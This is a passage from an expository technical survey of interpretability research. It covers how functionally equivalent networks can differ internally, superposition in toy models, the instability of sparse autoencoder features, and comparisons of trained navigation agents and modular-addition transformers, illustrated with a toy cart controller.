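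The networks also differ in which situations produce similar activations. Suppose that $\hat x = 1$ and $r = 0$ in one situation, and $\hat x = 0$ and $r = 1$ in another. In A, the activations are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which are perpendicular. In B, they are $(1, \tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12, 1)$, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. Someone who compared activations would conclude that the two situations are very similar in B but have nothing in common in A.

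### All the solutions of a linear task

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes every pair of weight matrices $W_1, W_2$ that reaches the lowest possible training error in a two-layer linear network. The network computes $\hat y = W_2 W_1 x$, where the input weights $W_1$ turn an input into hidden activations and the output weights $W_2$ turn those into an output. The hidden layer must be at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output.

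The description divides input directions into three kinds. In the example, the correct action depends only on the difference $r - \hat x$, so that direction is relevant. The sum $r + \hat x$ varies during training but never affects the correct action, so it is irrelevant. A direction in which the training inputs never vary is unobserved. The networks with the lowest training error include three narrower classes, each defined by an additional requirement.

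| Class | Requirement beyond the lowest training error | Hidden activations for the training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| General | None | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | Smallest overall map $W_2W_1$ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | Smallest sum of squared activations and squared output weights | Unique up to rotation or reflection |
| Minimum weight-norm | Smallest sum of squared weights | Unique up to rotation or reflection |

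The first two classes leave so much freedom because the least-squares requirement restricts only the product $W_2W_1$, not the individual matrices, so the output weights can undo almost anything the input weights do. The hidden layer may stretch, rotate or mix the relevant directions in any way that loses no information. It may also represent irrelevant directions, provided the output weights cancel them.

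Braun and colleagues trained a network to classify 16 items. A pea, for example, is alive, a plant and a vegetable. The network has 16 hidden units, so its hidden activations for all the items form a 16-by-16 grid, and the researchers chose weights that make this grid a picture of an elephant. The network still gives the right answers, but the similarities between its hidden activations no longer follow the classification, so they don't show that a pea is closer to other plants than to a bird.

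The last two classes rule this out because they penalize each layer separately. If a hidden direction is stretched by a factor $a$, the output weights that act on it can shrink by the same factor. The total penalty then has the form $p\,a^2 + q/a^2$, which is lowest at a single positive value of $a$. Rotations are still allowed because they preserve lengths. The two classes can still differ from each other. In the classification task, the similarities in the minimum representation-norm network follow the hierarchy of items, while those in the minimum weight-norm network reflect both the hierarchy and the statistics of the inputs.

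The same kind of penalty would settle the free scale in the cart's one-unit controller, which had an input weight of $a$ and an output weight of $-0.15/a$. The sum of squares is lowest when both weights have size 0.39, so the penalty picks out one realization. This differs from the textbook realization, which used the engineer's gains of 0.5 and 0.3.

This freedom makes common ways of comparing networks less reliable. Braun and colleagues took random walks through the solutions in each class and used linear regression to try to predict one network's hidden activations from another's. Success depended mainly on the networks' classes and only slightly on whether they computed the same function. A linear decoder trained on a network's activations at the start of a walk soon failed as the weights changed, although the network's output on the task stayed the same. A probe trained to detect a goal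 could fail in the same way.

### Which pressures narrow the choice

The hidden activations of real networks do not usually look arbitrary, so something may favor more orderly solutions. Braun and colleagues prove that selecting networks for good performance on new data does not favor them. The networks with the lowest error on a second dataset differ from the others only in how they respond to input directions absent from the first dataset, and their hidden activations for the original inputs remain almost arbitrary.

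Neither generalization to new test data nor robustness to noisy inputs can distinguish functionally equivalent networks, because both depend only on how a network maps inputs to outputs. Input noise changes the expected error by an amount that depends only on the size of $W_2W_1$, so robustness selects the whole least-squares class, including networks with very different hidden representations.

Noise in the weights is different because it disturbs the network's particular implementation of the function. Braun and colleagues prove that the expected error then grows with the sum of the squared activations and the squared output weights, so only minimum representation-norm networks are maximally robust to this noise. These networks must have what they call a task-specific representation, in which the training data fully determine which inputs have similar activations.

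In the cart example, this pressure tends to combine the goal and the estimate rather than separate them. Suppose $\hat x$ and $r$ vary independently with mean zero and variance 1, and each of the network's six weights receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then no two-unit network that computes this action is more robust than Network C below.

| Network | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Action | Resting place with $h_2$ silenced | Mean squared error from weight noise |
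|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $\hat x$ | $r$ | $-\tfrac12 h_1 + \tfrac12 h_2$ | $0$ | 0.030 |
| B | $\hat x + \tfrac12 r$ | $\tfrac12\hat x + r$ | $-h_1 + h_2$ | $-\tfrac12 r$ | 0.065 |
| C | $\tfrac12(r - \hat x)$ | $\tfrac12(r - \hat x)$ | $\tfrac12 h_1 + \tfrac12 h_2$ | $r$ | 0.020 |

Both of C's units carry only the gap between setpoint and estimate. Silencing one halves the gain but leaves the resting place at $r$. The activations don't determine the setpoint, since a setpoint of 10 with the cart at 4 produces the same values as a setpoint of 6 with the cart at 0. An edit can still move the cart's resting place. Adding $\tfrac12$ to both units has the same effect as raising the setpoint by 1 or lowering the estimate by 1, and nothing in the network makes one description more correct than the other.

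A pressure that makes the representation nearly unique can also remove the goal as a separate quantity. This depends on the task, because if the network also had to display its estimate, it would need to represent both quantities, and C would no longer be enough.

### Adding neurons to a ReLU network

Braun and colleagues found similar freedom in a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons, trained to recognize handwritten digits. They adjusted its weights until its activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while keeping the predicted digit the same for every training image. This is agreement on a distribution rather than functional equivalence, because the network's scores for each digit and its answers on new images could change.

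A stricter test modified eight trained networks in ways that should not affect their output, by rescaling neurons, splitting neurons into duplicates, or adding neurons with no output weight. None of these changes made the networks more sensitive to noisy inputs, but all of them made the error rise faster when noise was added to the weights. Splitting neurons had the smallest effect because the duplicates' errors partly averaged out. A fourth change altered weights that respond only to input directions absent from the training images. It preserved the networks' outputs only on images of the kind used in training, and it made the networks sensitive to input noise because the noise contained those directions.

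Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, turn these experiments into a theory for networks with one hidden layer. They show that a broad class of parameter symmetries affects the hidden activations in only three ways, by adding features, duplicating them or scaling them. (A feature here is one neuron's activation across all the inputs.)

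Two of their small networks show what adding a feature can do. Both solve the XOR task, which is to output a positive number when two inputs of $+1$ or $-1$ have opposite signs and a negative number otherwise. With $d = x_2 - x_1$ and $s = x_1 + x_2$, and with the weights rescaled for convenience, they compute

$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(d) - \mathrm{ReLU}(d+2) + 1,$$
$$g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(s+2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s) - 1.$$

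Both networks correctly output $+1$ or $-1$ on all four inputs, but they are different functions, since at $(0,0)$ the first outputs $-1$ and the second $+1$. Within each network, the similarity of two inputs can be measured by the dot product of their internal activations. The four inputs form six pairs, and the correlation between the two networks' six similarity values is about $-0.03$.

Adding the neuron $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s+2)$ to the first network with an output weight of zero leaves the network's function unchanged, including at $(0,0)$. But the correlation with the second network rises to 0.99, because the added neuron dominates the similarity values. A researcher relying on this measure would conclude that the two networks work in the same way.

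Theiss and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks, adding neurons widens the range of possible correlations with any fixed comparison, up to a limit that does not depend on what the network computes. If none of $P$ test inputs is a weighted combination of the others, with weights that sum to one, the correlation can be made arbitrarily close to 1 or $-1$. This takes at most $P(P-1)/2 - 1$ neurons beyond the minimum, or 44 for ten test inputs.

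Through all these changes, the network must keep at least one neuron at each threshold that produces a bend in its function. The heater network must therefore keep a neuron that switches at the setpoint, however many other neurons it has. But ten copies of that neuron may share its output equally, and silencing one would then weaken the heating by only a tenth.

A penalty on the sum of squared weights again narrows the set of equivalent networks. The idle neuron in the XOR example adds 54 to that sum and contributes nothing to the output, so the penalty would remove it. Theiss and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, all the equivalent networks with the smallest sum have the same similarity values, whatever their width. The six types of XOR network they study meet these conditions.

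Penalizing activations can fail where penalizing weights works. For example, a network that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$ might be tested only on the inputs $-1$, 0 and 1. Its one neuron is always off on these inputs, so its incoming weights can grow indefinitely without increasing the penalty while its output weight shrinks toward zero. The penalty keeps falling without reaching a minimum. An activation penalty therefore does not constrain a neuron that matters only on inputs outside the test set.

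Theiss and colleagues attribute to Cao and Yamins the idea that difficult tasks leave fewer solutions, so capable networks will converge on one organization. Theiss and colleagues reply that this need not hold if networks grow along with their tasks. A harder function may require more neurons of a particular kind, but a larger network also has more room for idle and duplicate neurons. Task difficulty therefore can't reduce the number of solutions unless something also limits the network. Their list of symmetries may also be incomplete, even for networks with one hidden layer, so networks that behave alike could differ internally in more ways than the list covers.

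### Two ways to draw a skull

The elephants and idle neurons are deliberately artificial. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that arose in less contrived ways. Its orderly networks come from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small network produced each picture by converting each pixel's coordinates into a color. Visitors chose the parents of each new generation from 15 pictures, and an evolutionary algorithm varied the networks' weights and connections.

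The researchers took three of these networks, which draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and rewrote each one as a standard layered network that performs the same computation. They then trained the same architecture from random weights to reproduce each picture, using gradient descent for 100,000 steps. The trained networks draw pictures that look identical to the originals.

Each input is a point in the picture, so the activations of each hidden neuron can also be displayed as a picture. In the original skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained copy, the two sides match only in the final output, and the hidden neurons show irregular patchworks. Kumar and colleagues call the original network's representation unified and factored, because it encodes each regularity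 once and keeps independent features apart. They call the copy's representation fractured and entangled.

They then changed one weight at a time. In the original skull network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the original apple network, a single weight swings the stem. In the trained copies, changing a weight usually distorts the whole picture. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the representations in the originals and the copies as equivalent under observation but different under intervention.

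The networks match closely on a grid of 256 by 256 pixels. This is agreement on a distribution of inputs, although Kumar and colleagues describe the picture as the network's behavior for all possible inputs. The irregular patterns inside the trained copy might affect its output between the pixels, which one could check by drawing both pictures at a higher resolution.

Another objection is that the trained network might be orderly in other coordinates, as network B is. Kumar and colleagues tested this by redrawing the activations along their directions of greatest variation, but the result looked only slightly more organized. They also changed weights along random directions, which does not depend on the choice of axes within a layer. The original still changed in meaningful ways, while the copy still became distorted. A simple rotation is therefore an unlikely explanation, though these tests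 can't exclude every recoding. The disorder also appeared in standard ReLU networks, so the unusual mixture of activation functions in the Picbreeder networks did not cause it.

The cause of the difference is less clear. The Picbreeder skull descended from pictures that were already symmetric, its network grew gradually, and people chose its ancestors partly for their looks. The trained copy had one target from the start. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm, given a fixed picture to reproduce, found networks with far more neurons and connections than the originals. That suggests the fixed target matters more than gradient descent. They also say that training on many skulls, or with a different architecture, might produce a more unified network.

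Kumar and colleagues look for signs of fracture in the behavior of language models. GPT-3, a model from 2020, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in three out of three attempts but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong in three out of three. This is reasonable evidence that the model's arithmetic depended on the kind of object. GPT-4 answered correctly, but Kumar and colleagues concede that it could have either a single procedure for adding or separate ones with better coverage, so its consistent answers do not establish a unified procedure.

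A difference in internal representation can affect what a network learns next. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) uses the function $|x|$ as an example. One network might compute it as $k\,[\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)]$ with $k = 1$, and another as $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + b\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ with $a = b = 1$. Suppose further training on only positive inputs raises the slope there to 1.2. Changing $k$ in the first network also makes the negative side steeper, while changing $a$ in the second leaves the negative side as it was. Which outcome is better depends on whether the symmetry was intended.

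Lehman and Stanley repeatedly retrained networks on part of the input range, first toward a variation of the original pattern and then back to the original. When the variation suited the orderly networks' internal organization, they lost much less of the pattern on the rest of the range than the fractured networks did. So a developer who retrains a network to pursue a different goal in some situations may not be able to tell from its current behavior whether the change will carry over to others.

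### From possible to typical

Networks A and B are both possible, but that doesn't show how often training would produce either. Braun and colleagues state that their analysis does not consider how a network would reach a given solution. They produced their elephants with an optimizer designed to draw them. They suggest that ordinary gradient descent may be inherently biased toward solutions with small weights, which would make the stranger constructions rare in practice.

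Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 two-neuron networks on XOR from random starting weights, and 296 reached a very low error. These fell into six types. The two most common accounted for 88 and 83 networks, and the others for between 25 and 34 each. The types compute different functions that agree on the four training inputs, so the counts show how often training found each function, not how often it found each realization of the same function. The counts might also change with another optimizer or another choice of starting weights.

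For the Picbreeder pictures, how organized a network's features become seems to depend heavily on the setup. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the original networks' sparse wiring, reset the weights to random values and trained them by gradient descent. The resulting networks were partly organized, with many left-right symmetric features. They also developed a method that repeatedly removes neurons whose activations closely resemble those of another neuron in the same layer, then retrains the network. It reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its features more orderly. Three standard methods for removing weights did not make the features more orderly, even when they left the same number of weights.

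To measure order, Do and colleagues changed each nonzero weight slightly and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed its subject, such as a skull. Their score is the share of weights that pass this test. For each picture, the score peaked at a particular depth and fell quickly with more or fewer layers. The score is a rough measure, because a weight with almost no effect on the picture also passes. Still, these results are evidence that gradient descent doesn't inevitably produce the disorder in the trained skull network, since training on the same picture gave more or less orderly networks depending on their depth and wiring.

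## Superposition: several quantities sharing the same units

A change of coordinates can separate two quantities that a network mixes across two units, but it can't give three quantities in two units a unit each. The second case is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to find out when it arises. They call the quantities features, meaning properties of the input, such as a floppy ear in a picture of a dog. (Theiss and colleagues used the same word for one neuron's activation.) The network represents each feature as a direction in activation space, and a stronger feature moves the activations further along its direction.

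### Three features in two units

The toy model has to pass a list of features through a smaller number of hidden units and reproduce the list on the other side. Suppose a delivery cart has three features: $f_1$ is how low its battery is, $f_2$ is the distance to the target of its current order, and $f_3$ is how close an obstacle is. Each lies between 0 and 1 and is usually 0. For example, $f_2$ is 0 whenever no order is open. Two hidden units carry all three:

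$$h_1 = f_1 - 0.5 f_2 - 0.5 f_3, \qquad h_2 = 0.87\,(f_2 - f_3).$$

The three directions are $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$, which are 120 degrees apart. The output layer measures the activations along each direction and applies a ReLU. For the target, this gives

$$y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-0.5\,h_1 + 0.87\,h_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(f_2 - 0.5 f_1 - 0.5 f_3),$$

and the other two readouts follow the same pattern. Each active feature therefore subtracts half its value from the other two readouts, an effect known as interference.

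If the target is the only active feature and equals 0.8, the three sums are $-0.4$, 0.8 and $-0.4$. The ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, so the output is exactly right. If the battery and target features both equal 1, each readout is 0.5. If the battery feature is 1 and the target is 0.4, the target's sum is $-0.1$, so the ReLU outputs 0 for the target. When all three features equal 1, their contributions cancel and both hidden units are zero.

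A network with three hidden units could give each feature its own unit and reproduce every list correctly. It agrees with the two-unit network when at most one feature is active and differs when two or more are. If each feature is independently active 2 percent of the time, the two networks disagree on about one input in 850. How often they agree depends on the input distribution, and a tester who tried the features one at a time would never find the difference.

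The errors don't show that the features share units, either. Another three-unit network could store $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ separately and give each readout a weight of 1 on its own feature and $-0.5$ on the other two. It would compute the same function as the two-unit network, with the same errors, but silencing its second unit would remove only the target. But a researcher who knows that the layer has only two units can infer that the features share them.

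### Why rare features share

Superposition is worthwhile when features are sparse, meaning rarely active. Suppose one hidden unit has to serve two equally important features, each active with probability $p$ and then equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. The network could keep the first feature and always guess the average for the second, which gives a mean squared error of

$$\frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}.$$

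The network could instead store the difference $h = f_1 - f_2$ and read out $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. This is exact unless both features are active, and its error is $p^2/3$. For $p = 0.02$, that is about a fiftieth of the error from guessing. Guessing is better when $p > 4/7$.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks on this problem and found similarly sharp changes between leaving a feature out, giving it its own dimension and storing it in superposition. In one experiment, they put five features of varying importance into two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones their own dimensions. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, the network stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. Without the ReLU, interference would remain in the output, and a linear network never gains by storing more features than it has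 dimensions.

Which features occur together also affects the arrangement. The trained networks tended to place features that never occur together in opposite directions. If the cart can have only one of two targets at a time, a single unit might be positive for one and negative for the other, and silencing that unit would remove both. When two features always occurred together and space was limited, the networks sometimes stored only a combination of them. If the cart's target always comes with a particular signal, its network might therefore have no separate direction for the target.

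### A target with no unit of its own

In the two-unit cart, the target feature changes the activations of both hidden units, which are also used for other features. The table lists the battery, target and obstacle readouts, in that order, when one feature equals 1 and a unit is silenced.

| Active feature | Intact network | Unit 1 silenced | Unit 2 silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
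| Target | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Obstacle | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.75 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |

Silencing the first unit leaves three quarters of the target but removes the battery warning entirely. Silencing the second makes a target and an obstacle indistinguishable. Neither edit deletes the target, and both damage other quantities.

As with a transformer's residual stream, rotating the hidden layer can leave the function unchanged. One such rotation aligns the target's direction with the second unit. Setting that unit to zero deletes the target, but it also lowers the battery and obstacle readouts to 0.75, because their directions are not perpendicular to the target's. This edit is equivalent to removing the target's direction from the original network's activations.

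When the target is the only active feature, a fixed weighted sum of the two activations recovers it exactly, so the target is decodable along a direction. But it isn't localized there, because in a layer this small an edit along that direction can also disturb the other features. Adding $(-0.5, 0.87)$ to the activations correctly sets the target to 1 if no other feature is active. If the battery feature is 1, the same addition sets the target to only 0.5 and halves the battery readout.

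### Goals that are always in force

Superposition suits a goal that is active only some of the time, because interference matters only when other features are active too. A permanent goal would interfere with every feature that shares its units. For example, if the cart's target were always 1, the battery readout would be $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1 - 0.5)$ even with no obstacle, and the cart would ignore any battery shortage below half.

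A bias could add the missing 0.5 back. But if the target never changes, the output layer can supply the target itself as a bias, so the hidden units don't need to represent it. The toy model does something similar when it sets a feature it doesn't represent to its average value. So a goal the network always has might be stored in the biases or other weights, with no activation that rises when the network pursues it. This is reasoning from the toy model, not a finding about trained agents.

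Superposition depends on how often a goal is in force across training. An instruction that a language model follows through an entire conversation could still be very rare in its training data, which would make it a good candidate for superposition. A bias can't supply a goal that is always present but varies in value, such as a setpoint that an operator chooses for each run. In the toy model, features of this kind get their own dimensions if they are important enough.

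### Computing with shared neurons

*Compressed Computation* (2025) reports a result by Adler and Shavit that a layer can store exponentially more features than a network of equal size can compute with. Capacity for computation is therefore scarcer than capacity for storage, which is a reason for computations, as well as stored features, to share neurons.

Elhage and colleagues tested this with the absolute value, which normally takes two ReLU neurons per feature, one for each sign. They trained a network with 40 neurons to compute it for 100 features. Each neuron helped compute the absolute value of only one feature when the features were always active, but of many when each feature was active only 0.1 percent of the time.

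Some neurons in these networks served only to cancel errors caused by other neurons. In one pattern, a neuron has input weights of 2 from feature A and $-\tfrac12$ from feature B, and output weights of $\tfrac12$ to A and 2 to B. When A equals 1, the neuron's activation is 2, so it correctly adds 1 to A's output but also adds 4 to B's. A second neuron lowers B's output whenever this happens, and the final ReLU sets any negative remainder to zero. A researcher who silenced the second neuron would see a large false signal for B whenever A was present, and might wrongly conclude that the neuron carried one of the two features.

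Performance alone is poor evidence that a network computes in superposition. Dan Braun and four co-authors proposed a toy model with 50 neurons that appeared to compute the ReLU of 100 features. Its error was lower than if it had computed 50 of them perfectly and ignored the rest. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced this advantage to an unintended part of the design, which mixed small amounts of the other inputs into each target output. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing, up to a limit, and vanished when they removed the mixing, even from a network already trained with it.

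Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing and changed how training penalized errors. With the usual squared error, the network still computed only half the features. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, it computed all 100 about equally well. The best design without superposition had 26 times as much error as this network by that measure.

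In the trained network, each feature strongly activates a set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 such sets. The researchers copied one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons. For every pair with sets of equal size, the strongest output was then the second feature. This is good evidence that the set identifies the feature. But silencing a whole set would also remove at least one neuron from roughly half of the other features' sets. A set has about 5.5 neurons, each shared with about ten other features, which makes about 55 overlaps, most of them with different features.

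The particular set of neurons assigned to each feature has little effect on the error. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced the sets with ones they designed, using three adjustable numbers for all the weights, and the error rose by only about 12 percent. Networks with nearly the same performance can therefore assign a feature to quite different neurons. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that this result applies to one task in a one-layer network, so it doesn't establish how larger networks compute.

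*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) reports that several features can come to share a neuron during training, even when the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

### Separating the features afterwards

Sparsity makes it possible in principle to recover the features from the activations. Usually at most one feature is active, so if $h_1$ were plotted against $h_2$ for many of the cart's inputs, most of the points would lie on three rays 120 degrees apart. An observer could find the three directions from this plot without knowing anything about batteries, targets or obstacles.

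This can fail when more features are active at once. A full battery warning together with a full target gives the activations $(0.5, 0.87)$, and so would an obstacle feature of $-1$ if features could be negative. According to *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025), any combination of up to $m$ features has a unique explanation if the smallest linearly dependent set of directions has more than $2m$ members. The cart's smallest dependent set has three members, so the condition holds for one active feature but not for two.

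Researchers usually look for the directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long list called a dictionary. The dictionary's entries, called latents, are candidate features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations and changed only the random starting weights. Two runs on the language model Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, shared only 30 percent of their latents. Two runs on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42 percent. Even among nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of a run's latents appeared in none of the others.

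Every run used the same language model, so the differences between the dictionaries are evidence about the method more than about the model. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from 96 runs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in another run about 75 percent of the time. About 52 percent of latents reappeared in nearly every run and 10 percent in almost none. These figures are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because Gerasimov and colleagues matched latents using only the directions that rebuild the activations, while Paulo and Belrose also compared the weights that detect each latent.

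The stable latents also contributed most to the rebuilt activations and to GPT-2's predictions. Removing unstable ones had little effect on either, even when the researchers removed four times as many. The unstable latents spanned similar subspaces in different runs, which suggests that the autoencoders often found the same region and divided it differently. In an artificial test, Gerasimov and colleagues put 20 of 100 true features in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a latent from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of other runs.

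Stability also depends on the type of autoencoder. The main experiments used one that keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each input. An older type, which penalizes the total activation instead, gave more reproducible latents, with 81 percent stable and almost none unstable. But it was less accurate, explaining 83 percent of the variation in the activations, compared with 89 percent for the newer type at a similar sparsity.

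Dictionary size also matters. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes for the same model. Larger dictionaries contained features that smaller ones missed, but they also combined features. For instance, a small dictionary might describe a blue square with one latent for blue and another for square, while a larger one uses a single latent for blue squares, which is sparser. Similarly, a cart's "deliver" and "kitchen" could become a single latent for "deliver to the kitchen", leaving no latent for delivery in general.

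To test whether the latents in large dictionaries are combinations of simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the directions of a 49,152-latent dictionary. With 2,304 entries, it explained 55 percent of their variation. A latent for Einstein, for example, split into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. Some latents may not be combinations, since 45 percent of the variation was unexplained. Still, the results are good evidence that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features.

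Artificial data allow a stricter test, because the true features are known. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), at most 3.6 percent of the true features in any run had a separate latent pointing in almost the same direction (cosine above 0.95). The features were recoverable in principle, so the failure was in what the autoencoders learned. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries learned by sparse autoencoders meet the conditions for a unique decomposition.

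These methods are least suited to goals that are always active or always accompany something else. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstructing the activations cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together, without further assumptions. If a goal adds the same constant to every activation, an autoencoder can put that constant in its bias, where it will not appear as a latent.

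### The case for treating directions as parts

One reply is that superposition is no obstacle, because directions were always the right parts to look for. The next layer takes weighted sums of activations, so it can use a direction as easily as a single unit. On this view, no single unit has to represent a target, just as neither map coordinate alone gives the distance to a town to the northeast.

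The case is also stronger in larger layers than in the cart example. There, removing the target's direction reduced the other features' readouts by a quarter, because the fraction lost is the square of the cosine between the directions, which was $-0.5$. In a layer with 1,000 units, two randomly chosen directions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in magnitude, so removing one would reduce the other's readout by about 0.1%. Elhage and colleagues note that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units. The small losses can add up if many features are active, but sparsity limits this.

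In the toy model, the weights separate the features more cleanly than the activations do. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) treats the weights that carry one feature into the hidden layer as one mechanism. In the cart, no single unit carries only the target, but the target has its own two input weights. Setting them to zero removes the target for every input and leaves the battery and obstacle contributions unchanged.

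This is a good answer to the claim that sharing units rules out localization. It works best where the network only stores and transmits features, as in the residual stream of a transformer. Where ReLU neurons compute with shared activations, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so the effect of a direction depends on which other features are active. The edit to the input weights was also easy because the target had its own input. In a language model, the inputs to a layer are often in superposition already, so a researcher would first have to find the target's direction.

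Even a correct list of directions can give a misleading account of what a network does. If the cart's battery and target features both equal 1, the hidden activations are $(0.5, 0.87)$. A researcher who knows the three directions, and knows that features are never negative and that at most two are active, can work out that both equal 1. But the cart's output layer gives 0.5 for each. The researcher would report the full distance to the target, but the cart would behave as if the target were half as far away.

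## Networks trained on the same task and compared inside

Researchers train many networks on the same task and compare their internals to see which organizations training produces. These comparisons help show what a network's behavior reveals about its internals only if the networks behave alike, and in most of these studies their behavior matches only partly.

### Agents that steer to a remembered target

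The study closest to the example of the cart's estimator and regulator is a neuroscience paper, *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* (Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki, 2024), which trained agents on a task that macaques had learned. A target appears on a virtual ground plane, one to four meters away, and vanishes after 0.3 seconds. The agent steers with a joystick and earns a reward if it stops within 65 centimeters of the target. It has no landmarks, so it must work out its position from noisy readings of its speed and a copy of its last joystick command.

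Each agent had an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which estimated the future reward an action would bring. Training used the critic's estimates to improve the actor, and after training only the actor ran. The researchers built both networks in two versions with similar numbers of weights. In the holistic version, a single recurrent layer of 220 units did all the computation. In the modular version, a recurrent layer of 128 units fed two memoryless layers of ReLU neurons, so only the recurrent layer could keep track of position. The modular critic received the current action only in its ReLU layers, so it had to compute the action's value there. The modular actor had no similar constraint, so its recurrent layer could compute the action and pass it on.

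The researchers trained all four combinations of actor and critic, each from eight random starting points, and tested whether the agents relied more on their speed readings or on predictions from their joystick commands. The noise in an agent's motion had twice the standard deviation of the noise in its readings, so the best estimator, a version of the Kalman filter, gives the reading a weight of 0.8 and the prediction a weight of 0.2. An agent that relies on the readings should lose the most accuracy when the readings get noisier, so the researchers raised the two kinds of noise in 25 combinations and measured the drop in accuracy. They compared the pattern with those of two reference agents with built-in filters, one that favored the readings and one that favored the predictions.

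The fully modular agents resembled the filter that favored the readings, which were more reliable. The agents with holistic critics, including those whose actors had the modular wiring, resembled the other filter and relied more on the less reliable source. The belief rule an actor learned therefore depended on its critic, which is absent when the agent is in use, and a researcher could not have predicted the rule from the actor's wiring.

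Zhang and colleagues could read a usable estimate of position from each agent's recurrent units with a linear decoder, and the errors were small for every architecture under the training conditions. Performance differed when they made the joystick 1.5 or 2 times as strong, or pushed the agents off course. The decoded positions of agents with holistic critics drifted further from the truth, and these agents stopped further from the target. The fully modular agents did best, with errors comparable to the monkeys'. After ten times as much training, the holistic agents learned to weigh the two sources correctly but still coped worse with the changes.

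A larger comparison of five critics and three actors suggests that the number of parts did not explain the advantage over the holistic agents. Two of the critics had the same parts in the same order and differed only in whether the first part also received the current action. The critic whose first part did not receive the action did better. The advantage also reversed when the readings were much noisier than in training, because the holistic agents had learned to rely less on the readings.

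Even the reference agent with a built-in filter departs from the textbook picture, because its estimator holds the target. The filter begins each trial with a position equal to minus the target's location, so from then on it tracks the gap between agent and target. The regulator, which chooses actions, never receives the target separately and only drives this gap toward zero, as in the cart example, where a unit carried $\hat x - r$.

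### Whether the agents matched

By the end of training, every kind of agent stopped close to its targets and earned rewards reliably. But agents with holistic critics took longer, more curved paths and earned fewer rewards per second. The modular agents tended to stop near the edge of the reward zone, which saved time, while the holistic ones stopped nearer the center. An observer could therefore tell the two kinds apart without changing the task.

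The match is weaker still because of how the researchers chose which weights to test. They saved each agent's weights every 500 trials and, for each test task, used the saved weights that earned the highest reward rate on that task. The weights used for the strong-joystick test may therefore come from a different point in training than the weights that did best on the original task. Every architecture had the same advantage, so the ranking is still informative. The study shows that agents with similar success rates can differ in their beliefs and movements, and that architecture affects which solution training finds. It doesn't show that agents with identical behavior can differ inside.

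The researchers also imposed the modular structure by hand, and it is less clear whether training produces such structure without help. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* cites two studies in which networks became modular when training penalized their connections, but notes that both needed an additional regularization or optimization technique.

### The clock and the pizza

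Modular addition allows a cleaner comparison because researchers can check every possible input. The network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ and must output the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $n$. For $n = 59$, there are only 3,481 pairs. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues found two ways that small transformers solve this task.

Both start by placing the numbers around a circle. With $w = 2\pi k/n$, where the frequency $k$ is the number of times the sequence goes around, the number $a$ becomes the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$. The clock algorithm adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates, since

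$$\cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb = \cos w(a+b),$$

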